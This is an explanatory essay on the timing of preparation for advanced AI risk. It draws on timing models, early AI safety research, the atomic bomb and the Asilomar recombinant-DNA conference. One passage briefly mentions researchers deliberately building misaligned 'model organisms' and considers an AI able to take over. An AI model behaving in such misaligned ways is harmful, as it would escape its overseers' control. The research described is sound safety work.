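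*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

A handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, estimated the three ratios, and their median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as work on the later one, even though the researchers thought AI was four to five times more likely to arrive in the later period. The result comes mostly from the last ratio, their guess that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total.

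That calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much people do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1 percent to the total now keeps it 1 percent higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1 percent is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Future effort then drops out of the formula, leaving the first ratio and a new one comparing past work on the two problems. The median estimate of the new ratio was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. Work on the later problem is therefore worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the earlier one.

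He believed the truth lay somewhere between the two models. The first model's result also ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimate for each ratio, to about 150, using the highest. The model therefore shows that an unlikely early arrival can deserve more work than a likely late one, but it doesn't show that this was the case in 2015.

Later events partly support the assumption that effort would grow. *AI in 2025*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an "explosion of interest" in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) since the launch of ChatGPT. This growth doesn't fit the second model very well, because a product, rather than earlier research on the danger, attracted most of the newcomers.

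The probabilities have changed even more. On the illustrative curve above, AI has a 54 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 30 percent chance of arriving in the following 50, so the first ratio is about 1.8 instead of 0.22. If the relevance of today's work is unchanged, then under the first model it would be better to work on the later problem now only if that problem were going to receive less than 40 percent as much work as the early one, even though people would have decades longer to work on it. In 2015 the argument was aimed at people who thought early arrival improbable, and most of them would now accept its conclusion on probability alone.

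Preparation that AI interrupts after a year has some value under the formula but none in the worked example. The formula is more realistic for work such as cataloguing the ways AI systems fail, which is useful from the first entry, while the worked example better fits a treaty, since a half-negotiated one protects nobody.

### Saving money for later

People with money to give face the same choice, except that unspent money earns interest. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked how fast a single fund should spend if it wanted the best chance of a good outcome. Their imaginary fund buys research and influence over AI developers, both with diminishing returns. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so that the first purchases achieve little, the next achieve a lot and the last achieve little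 again. A computer then searches for the spending plan that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates. It suggested these rough shares of the fund for each year up to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

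At the time, funders concerned about AI were spending at most 3 percent a year. The lowest figure is for a hard problem and a late date, because only a late date gives the fund time to save enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

It is worth planning how to respond to a clear warning, but the hope of one is no reason to hold back money until it comes, as some people would. Cook and Corlouer tested a "fire alarm" that gives six months' certain notice and lets the fund spend a tenth of its money in that time. Their measure of success rose by 36 percent, or by 56 percent with a year's notice and a fifth of the money. The best plan with an alarm also involved more spending in the years before it than the best plan without one.

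The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the model has around 40 adjustable inputs and Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The fund also grows smoothly in the model, but $17 billion of the $32.3 billion they counted as available to causes of this kind was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. The risk of losing savings is another reason to spend them sooner.

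A related dispute is about leverage, meaning how much a given amount of work improves the outcome if AI arrives in a particular period, regardless of how likely that period is. Some people see more leverage in early arrival because few others would have time to help, and because today's researchers already know the systems and companies involved. Others see more in late arrival because a longer wait gives new researchers time to train and slow projects time to finish. It may also give governments time to prepare for the other problems AI brings, which would make survival worth more. If the future after arrival in 2035 were worth 1.3 times the future after arrival in 2027, work aimed at 2027 would have to remove 1.3 times as much risk to do as much good as work aimed at 2035.

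Whether to prepare for early or late arrival depends on who is preparing. A researcher who can start tomorrow has an advantage if AI comes soon, while a foundation with billions of dollars would struggle to spend them well in two years. Cook and Corlouer found that people who expect AI soon should seldom save money in the hope that it comes late. Spending fast can make sense even for those who expect a long wait, if influence over developers fades quickly or becomes expensive. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people who specialise in AI risk may now be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

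### Easy to steer, hard to foresee

These models are mostly about research and money. Laws have a further difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the first half of his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the car, which engineers could easily have redesigned in 1908, when nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol.

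The Collingridge dilemma combines Ord's nearsightedness with a strong reason to set a course early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls much the same problem in AI an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

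Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this flexibility costs money, and that people who can't predict any of the harm can't know how much flexibility to buy. Nobody in 1908 could have known how much to spend on monitoring the air for pollution from cars. But Croy also points out that total ignorance is rare, and that people in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car far better than anyone could predict those of the first petrol cars. He recommends including some options that are easy to correct, without requiring that all of them be.

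In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, who also reviewed Posner's book, checks Collingridge's dilemma against about forty years of experience. He finds that it is real but often milder than Collingridge thought. For example, a new kind of factory may emit a familiar pollutant, so regulators can judge the risk before they understand the factory. In aviation, nobody can foresee every accident, but a limited number of competent organisations can build several layers of protection into everything they do.

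Parson finds that technologies are harder to control when they are diffuse and poorly defined, or when their risks depend on how people choose to use them. He lists AI among the poorly defined ones. He notes that governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, and that this counts as a success only because the damage was not sudden or irreversible. A loss of control over AI might be sudden and irreversible. He proposes accepting controls earlier, on weaker evidence, and making them easy to tighten or loosen. This seems right for AI, because repealing a useless reporting rule is much easier than reversing a loss of control. The argument gives weaker support to measures that are themselves hard to undo.

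### What became of the early work on AI safety

AI safety research from before 2020 offers a test of these ideas, because the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Some researchers, including those at MIRI, avoided guessing at a design by studying the theory of intelligent agents in general. In 2015, MIRI researcher Nate Soares said the guiding question was what people would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. This work has had little influence on how companies train their models. MIRI (2024) announced in January that the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction, and by December its main focus was informing policymakers and the public.

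Others assumed that human-level AI might be built with methods much like the existing ones. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes their work in *What just happened?* (2026). The researcher Paul Christiano called such a system "prosaic AGI", because building it would require no fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He and his colleagues developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind people prefer. They began with simple behaviours in toy environments, and the method later carried over extremely well to language models. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained this way, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

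The researchers who focused on one kind of AI had far more practical effect than those who tried to cover every kind. Cotton-Barratt had suggested in 2015 that work aimed at the early arrival of AI might need to assume a particular kind, so that it would solve at least some cases. The nearsightedness Ord described did make early work less useful, but much less so for researchers who happened to guess correctly. The theoretical work may still prove useful, and Ngo is enthusiastic about using it to understand and align neural networks.

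The early methods that carried over did not solve the whole problem. David Krueger, a computer scientist who worked on them early, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that they did little to make AI trustworthy, as opposed to useful, and that he insisted the research agenda mention this limitation. More ambitious ideas from around 2018, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges, were meant to help people supervise machines cleverer than themselves. Ngo thinks the engineering soon became disconnected from these ideas. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) estimates that newer models are better aligned than older ones, but that the improvement is too small given the higher stakes.

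Some of today's most useful experiments could not have happened earlier because they need real models to study, which fits Ord's argument for later work. Researchers now deliberately create misaligned models, called "model organisms" after lab species such as fruit flies, to see how easily misalignment appears and which remedies work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* credits such research with many early demonstrations of misalignment. Researchers today may also be nearsighted about which kind of AI will matter. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* asks whether work on language models would help if the first AI able to take over were of another kind, which is what LeCun's predictions would imply.

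Early work can also change the date. Ngo argues that safety researchers sped up AI considerably, because their methods made language models pleasant to use and a project some of them joined for safety reasons led directly to ChatGPT. Christiano replies that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. The evidence from InstructGPT favours Ngo, because people preferred it to a GPT-3 model that had learned from examples. This doesn't show by how many years the work brought AI forward, since other companies might soon have found something similar.

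None of the models above includes this effect, but it can be added to the worked example. Suppose that fifteen years of preparation, starting now, also shortens the wait for AI. If it shortened the wait by 40 percent, the chance of being too late would rise from 46 to 61 percent, the same as if people had started preparing ten years later without changing when AI arrives. Ngo's evidence doesn't show an effect that large. Still, the possibility that preparation brings AI sooner is a reason to begin with work that doesn't make AI more attractive to customers, such as training inspectors or agreeing on who could order a halt.

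## Nuclear technology: from dismissal to bomb in twelve years

Unlike with AI, we know when the atomic bomb arrived and how much time people needed to prepare for it. The bomb is therefore a good test of whether a danger that experts called remote was too far off to worry about. In September 1933, the world's most eminent nuclear physicist told people not to expect power from the atom. Less than twelve years later, in July 1945, the United States tested an atomic bomb.

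### A novel, a speech and a traffic light

H. G. Wells imagined atomic war in *The World Set Free*, a novel he wrote in 1913 and published in 1914. In the book, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, a few months before the actual discovery. Industry learns to use atomic energy, and a world war in 1956 destroys the major cities with atomic bombs. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard recalled that the book impressed him greatly, but that he took it for fiction and didn't ask whether such things could happen.

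Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, addressed the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to the summary in *Nature*, he warned those who hoped to get power by changing one element into another that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". People who worry about AI, including Stuart Russell, often cite the remark to show how badly an expert can misjudge the future.

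In context, the remark was reasonable. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which a new machine fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei both have a positive charge and repel each other, so very few protons hit their target, and the machine used far more energy than the hits released. Power stations still don't use this method. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that Rutherford feared people might release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) mentions that he also privately told a minister at the War Office that he had a "strong hunch" nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war. His remark was right about the methods of 1933 but misled anyone who took it as a forecast.

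Szilard, who had moved to London to escape the Nazis, read about the speech in a newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of another method. The neutron, a particle discovered the year before, has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei and release four neutrons, then eight, in a chain reaction. About eighty doublings would split all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium, in roughly a millionth of a second. A bomb relies on this growth, which a reactor prevents by keeping the number of neutrons steady. Some neutrons escape through the material's surface, so the reaction continues only in a piece above a certain size, called the critical mass.

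Szilard understood the principle of a chain reaction but didn't know which element would work. He first suspected beryllium, but only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements, but hardly anyone was interested. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England", though he might in Russia. Experiments on indium failed too. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, and asked it to withdraw the application because he couldn't make the process work.

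### Fission and a 10 percent chance

That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, which they called fission. A heavy nucleus has more neutrons for each proton than a medium-sized one needs, so the two fragments release some of the extra neutrons, about 2.5 per fission on average. This made uranium the element Szilard had been looking for, and in January he cancelled his letter to the Admiralty.

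Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team in Italy did so but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and had little influence. In the six years before fission became public, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Ord writes that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then each thought of it independently within about a week. A breakthrough really had been needed, but knowing this didn't help anyone predict when it would come.

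Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret, and asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", perhaps 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange as part of the present debate about AI. The story comes from Szilard, who recorded it about twenty years later, so the exact figure may not be reliable.

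Fermi's 10 percent was a defensible estimate when nobody had measured how many neutrons fission releases, and the later success of the bomb doesn't prove it wrong. He and Rabi disagreed about whether a 10 percent chance of something so dangerous called for precautions. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down a startling result and to Szilard meant assuming the worst. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety experts thought it conservative to assume that progress would be faster.

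By the middle of March 1939, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that fission releases neutrons, but Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French team still thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were imagining a bomb made with tons of natural uranium, and Weart points out in *Scientists with a secret*, a history of the physicists' attempts at censorship, that they were entirely correct about that kind of bomb. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion, and separating it looked hopeless. Bohr said it could never be done without turning the United States into one huge factory.

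In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only "a pound or two". Their estimate was much too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it was far closer than an earlier published estimate of 44 tons. The factories also turned out to be affordable. At its peak the American project used about 0.4 percent of the country's GDP and employed about 125,000 people.

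Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Warning time is the time between the first credible sign that a danger is possible and its arrival. How much of it people had depends on which sign they should have found credible:

| Sign that a bomb was possible | Date | Time before the Trinity test |
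|---|---|---|
| Wells's novel | 1914 | 31 years |
| Szilard's idea of a chain reaction | September 1933 | 11 years 10 months |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| Frisch and Peierls's calculation | February 1940 | 5 years 5 months |
| First working reactor | December 1942 | 2 years 7 months |

An official who waited for a working chain reaction would have had less than three years to prepare before the first bomb, though it would have been silly to reorganise physics because of a novel. The war made these intervals unusually short. The American government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years of its programme and $1.8 billion in the next three, and it would hardly have spent that much in peacetime.

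### What Szilard's warnings achieved

Szilard is the standard example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and acted to make it safer. Katja Grace, who also leads the surveys of AI researchers, investigated whether this is true, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions. She credits him with predicting that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs might matter in the war with Germany. But his actions had much less effect than his predictions might suggest.

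Szilard applied for the patent in 1934, and the Admiralty kept it secret from 1936. He later said he had wanted it hidden because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean. In her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asks the historian how a patent was supposed to help, since patents usually make inventions more public. She isn't sure whether Szilard meant to conceal the idea or to bring it to the attention of the armed forces. The patent achieved neither aim, because the Admiralty made no use of it and, although it stayed secret until 1949, other physicists thought of the chain reaction without it.

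In 1935 Szilard also tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing dangerous results and share them only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to call action "premature" until it was too late. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected that he had taken out the patent for money.

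Szilard's second attempt came, in Weart's words, "within an inch of success". In March 1939 Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to delay the New York papers on neutrons, and Fermi gave way because he was in the minority. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists supported the plan. The French refused because Joliot-Curie's team doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and because an American news service had wrongly reported that another group had published the team's result first. On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, which began to support research.

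Szilard had more success keeping fission research secret the next year. He persuaded Columbia University to withhold Fermi's measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many. German scientists got their own measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also stopped the publication of a paper by Louis Turner on the element now called plutonium, the easier route to a bomb. By the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists was censoring fission research without government help.

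It is hard to say how much difference this made. Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. German physicists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb independently. Soviet scientists guessed that there was an American project when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme, but that this may not have mattered because the programme was so far behind for other reasons.

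He is best known for the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Physics World credits it with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. According to MIRI, Grace agrees that the letter alerted Roosevelt and led to an advisory committee on uranium, but doubts that the committee caused the work to speed up later. Much of the history supports her doubt. The committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed away a British report on how to build a bomb and did not show it to his scientists. They learned of the results only when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

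In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, Hatz (2025) describes Grace's verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best. Szilard's early technical work was largely wasted because he was testing the wrong elements. His early worrying was more useful. Turner sent him the plutonium paper for advice because Szilard was by then well known for his concern about secrecy. This fits the view in Ord's 2014 essay that such groundwork is worth more than early technical research.

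The alarm also helped produce the bomb. Frisch and Peierls started the British programme with a memorandum telling the government that the best answer to a German bomb was to have one too. Germany never came close to a working weapon, and Einstein said after the war that if he had known this, he "would have done nothing." Soviet spies also obtained thousands of pages of designs from the Allied projects. Ord thinks it was reasonable for the scientists to race Germany given what they knew, and that they had some notable successes, but that overall they did not clearly do more good than harm. Szilard was later glad that he had not pursued the chain reaction in Britain in the 1930s, because if he had, Germany might have built a bomb first.

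### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer and Teller led a group studying whether a fission bomb could make light nuclei fuse, which is how a hydrogen bomb works. Teller realised that the explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. He wondered whether nitrogen in the air, or hydrogen in the sea, might also start to fuse and release enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance.

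The physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would add to the hot air with the energy that the air's electrons would radiate away. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out wherever it starts. The group concluded that it would die out, and that Teller had feared otherwise only because his assumptions were so pessimistic.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, and energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required bombs far larger than any then under consideration, and another form of cooling would have added to the margin. The three physicists still called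 for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

This is a good model for checking in advance whether a technology could cause a catastrophe. The scientists asked the question three years before the test, identified a specific way the disaster could happen, and chose assumptions that overstated its likelihood. Compton's reaction suggests that a bad answer might have stopped the project.

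The checking was less admirable. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and that the scientists badly wanted the bomb to be safe to test. They also made the decision on behalf of everyone on Earth. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would have the force of 5 million tons of TNT, but it had three times that force. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other. They had worked on that calculation for much longer than on the one about the atmosphere.

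People can't be more confident in a calculation than they are in whoever did it. If physicists this good make a serious error once in a hundred attempts, their work alone can't show that a risk is below the one in ten million that Huw Price suggests as a limit. Ord would have liked a second team to study the problem separately and another group to argue against going ahead. If two teams each made a serious error once in a hundred attempts, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in ten thousand.

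German scientists had a similar worry about fission. The armaments minister Albert Speer recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop. Hitler disliked the idea that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule, but he joked that a good deal of time would pass before scientists set the globe on fire and that he would certainly not live to see it.

### Control after the fact

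In 1944, before the bomb existed, Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill rejected the idea at once. Little would have been lost by trying it, because Soviet spies inside the project were already passing its secrets to Moscow.

The first detailed American plan for international control of nuclear technology came in March 1946, seven months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading adviser, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The committee did not think inspecting national plants would be enough. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country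 would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union and did not include immediate punishment for violations.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told a United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, violators would face swift punishment that no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, but the United States would give up its bombs only later. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and having every country destroy its bombs within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. In December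 ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that the Baruch Plan had several problems, any one of which might have been fatal. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would have learned more than the Soviet Union could safely reveal. Any sequence of steps would have left one side exposed before the other. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and many American officials didn't want to give theirs up. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan.

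One problem was that most American policymakers again treated a nuclear danger as distant. They looked no more than about a decade ahead and expected their monopoly on the bomb to last for many years. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But two of the government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

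Later controls were less ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear material to check that nobody is diverting it to weapons, but it doesn't own the mines or plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

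The treaty took effect in 1970, 31 years after the discovery of fission and almost 25 years after the Trinity test. Preparation time, the time needed to find and adopt safeguards, was therefore several times longer than the warning time that fission gave. Starting earlier might not have produced a treaty sooner, because the political conditions for one did not yet exist. But having a plan ready can still matter. Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a frightening technology appears during a political crisis, as international ownership of the world's uranium did in 1946.

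Soviet spying also bears on when to do AI safety research. Ord finds that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes in roughly two months to two years, despite wartime secrecy and the isolation of Los Alamos. If AI projects leak as quickly, rivals will be close behind and the leading team will have almost no time to stop and think. He concludes that research on control, safety and ethics must go on alongside the development of AI. Some people have suggested instead building more powerful AI first and working out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence, but this assumes that the leading team will have time to spare.

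Ord admits that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including a network of spies who sympathised with communism. A project with better security or no serious rivals might have more time. His argument is also only about the last few years before success, and isn't a reason to have started in 1933. It does qualify his 2014 essay's advice to leave most direct research until later, because "later" can't mean the final months.

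### The predictions nobody remembers

Rutherford's remark is famous because the bomb worked. If uranium had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, which by Szilard's account Fermi thought much more likely, few people would now quote it. People forget most of the dismissed technologies that never arrived, so experts' dismissals look less reliable than they are.

Many fears and promises about nuclear technology came to nothing, the most important being the fear of a German bomb. In 1943 some leading Allied scientists also feared that Germany would poison food supplies with radioactive material from a reactor, and they worked out which substances would be most effective before deciding that such an attack was unlikely. After the war, many people expected atomic energy to provide very cheap electricity, and in 1958 Ford displayed a model of a car that would run on a small reactor.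 Wells, who was nearly right about 1933, also predicted that atomic war would lead to a world government.

Aircraft caused similar fears. Between the world wars, some people thought bombers might destroy civilisation, and Churchill was among those who wanted air power under international control. Bombing killed well over a million civilians in the Second World War, but civilisation survived without any such control.

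Some predicted disasters that never happened were real dangers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be part of the reason. Anyone who counts every disaster that didn't happen as a mistaken prediction will conclude that precautions are pointless, even when they worked.

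Ord writes that prominent scientists have often ridiculed ideas shortly before they became reality, and that strong dismissals are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem. To know how much weaker, we would also have to count the dismissals that turned out to be right, and nobody has a complete list. Suppose leading scientists dismiss a hundred technologies and five of them arrive within fifteen years. The scientists are right 95 percent of the time, but a historian could still cite five mistakes. If one of those five technologies is as dangerous as an atomic bomb, a 5 percent chance of being wrong is too high to justify ignoring all hundred.

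The nuclear case proves that a technology can go from being dismissed as moonshine to being a weapon in twelve years, but not that this is common. A fairer test would choose past cases by how closely they resemble the problem of AI, before looking at how they turned out. AI Impacts has begun such a collection of early efforts to address unfamiliar risks, including Szilard's patent. It first assesses how well each case fits, before examining whether the effort succeeded.

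## Biotechnology: acting before the harm appeared

In 1939 Szilard could not persuade all his fellow physicists to hold back their results. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some of their experiments, and they then wrote safety rules for them, before anyone had been harmed. They were worried about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. When scientists put this DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the DNA each time it divides and can carry out the new genetic instructions.

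### From one experiment to national rules

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to take DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan while taking a course, and her instructor, Bob Pollack, telephoned Berg to ask whether he realised how dangerous it was. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment.

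Berg's method of joining DNA was so laborious that few people could have copied it. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier one at a scientific conference, and the participants spent the evening discussing its hazards. The next morning they voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and to publish their request. David Baltimore (2022), a biologist who joined the effort, recalls that the academy was slow to respond, so Berg called a few people and put together a committee himself.

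In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. The committee had no power to enforce this moratorium, and some scientists thought it unnecessary, but they all observed it.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether the work could resume. The organisers doubted until the end that they would reach any agreement. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened the audience by explaining what might happen to scientists and their universities if an experiment injured someone. The next day a large majority supported the organisers' proposals. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the moratorium letter, voted against them.

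*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. It set out four levels of physical containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, and the highest required airlocks, showers and air pressure low enough to keep germs from drifting out. It added biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. It also ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs.

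The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, turned these proposals into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Scientists had to follow them to receive NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily. The guidelines allowed for regular review, and NIH began to relax them within three years, as laboratories made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious accidents. Today good high schools teach experiments of this type.

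### Foresight or a false alarm

The AI risk group MIRI published a study of these events to find out whether the usual story of scientists heading off a danger was true. The study, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), compares the biologists' situation with that of people preparing for advanced AI. In both cases the hazard was new and hard to reason about, and nobody could safely learn about it by letting the worst happen. But more leading scientists shared the concern in the biologists' field than in AI at the time of the study.

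The largest difference was in timing. Grace looked for signs that the Asilomar participants had acted against a danger fifteen or more years away, and found almost none. Baltimore told her that they had spent little time even on dangers five years away, because they had enough to do with what was already possible. The harm was still hypothetical, but laboratories could have started the experiments in question that month, so Asilomar is not an example of preparing for a distant danger, though people often cite it as one.

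The harm was also very uncertain. Participants called the risks speculative and complained about the lack of evidence, and many lacked training in infectious disease. Those who wanted precautions did not necessarily think harm was likely. But they could describe what they feared quite precisely, for example a gut bacterium that carried a cancer gene from person to person.

The danger proved close to zero. Biologists later learned that bacteria take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. The weakened strains of *E. coli* were hardier than their designers believed, so the precautions would have worked less well than planned if the danger had been real. Grace points out that the value of the precautions would also have depended on the type of disaster. If organisms escaped about once a month and precautions halved the chance of an outbreak, they would prevent half of the outbreaks of stomach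 aches, but would delay an outbreak that destroyed civilisation by about a month. The most definite benefit was accidental. Scientists had been moving into the field with no training in handling microbes, and the new rules forced them to learn.

Watson and others concluded that the pause and the rules that followed had been a mistake, because they held up promising research for seven months and burdened it for several more years to prevent a harm that was not going to happen. Admirers reply that nobody knew this in 1974. They are right that the outcome can't settle the matter, any more than it could for Fermi's 10 percent. Given what the biologists knew, a short pause followed by rules they could loosen was a sensible way to find out whether the research was dangerous. It was also close to the early, adjustable controls that Parson recommends.

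Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists would give up research that was too dangerous. Participants tended to regard their own experiments as safe and other people's as risky. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries too if the work had been his. Many participants wanted above all to avoid outside regulation, and a minority thought nobody should ever restrict science. The participants accepted a delay and some inconvenience, but nobody asked them to abandon the field.

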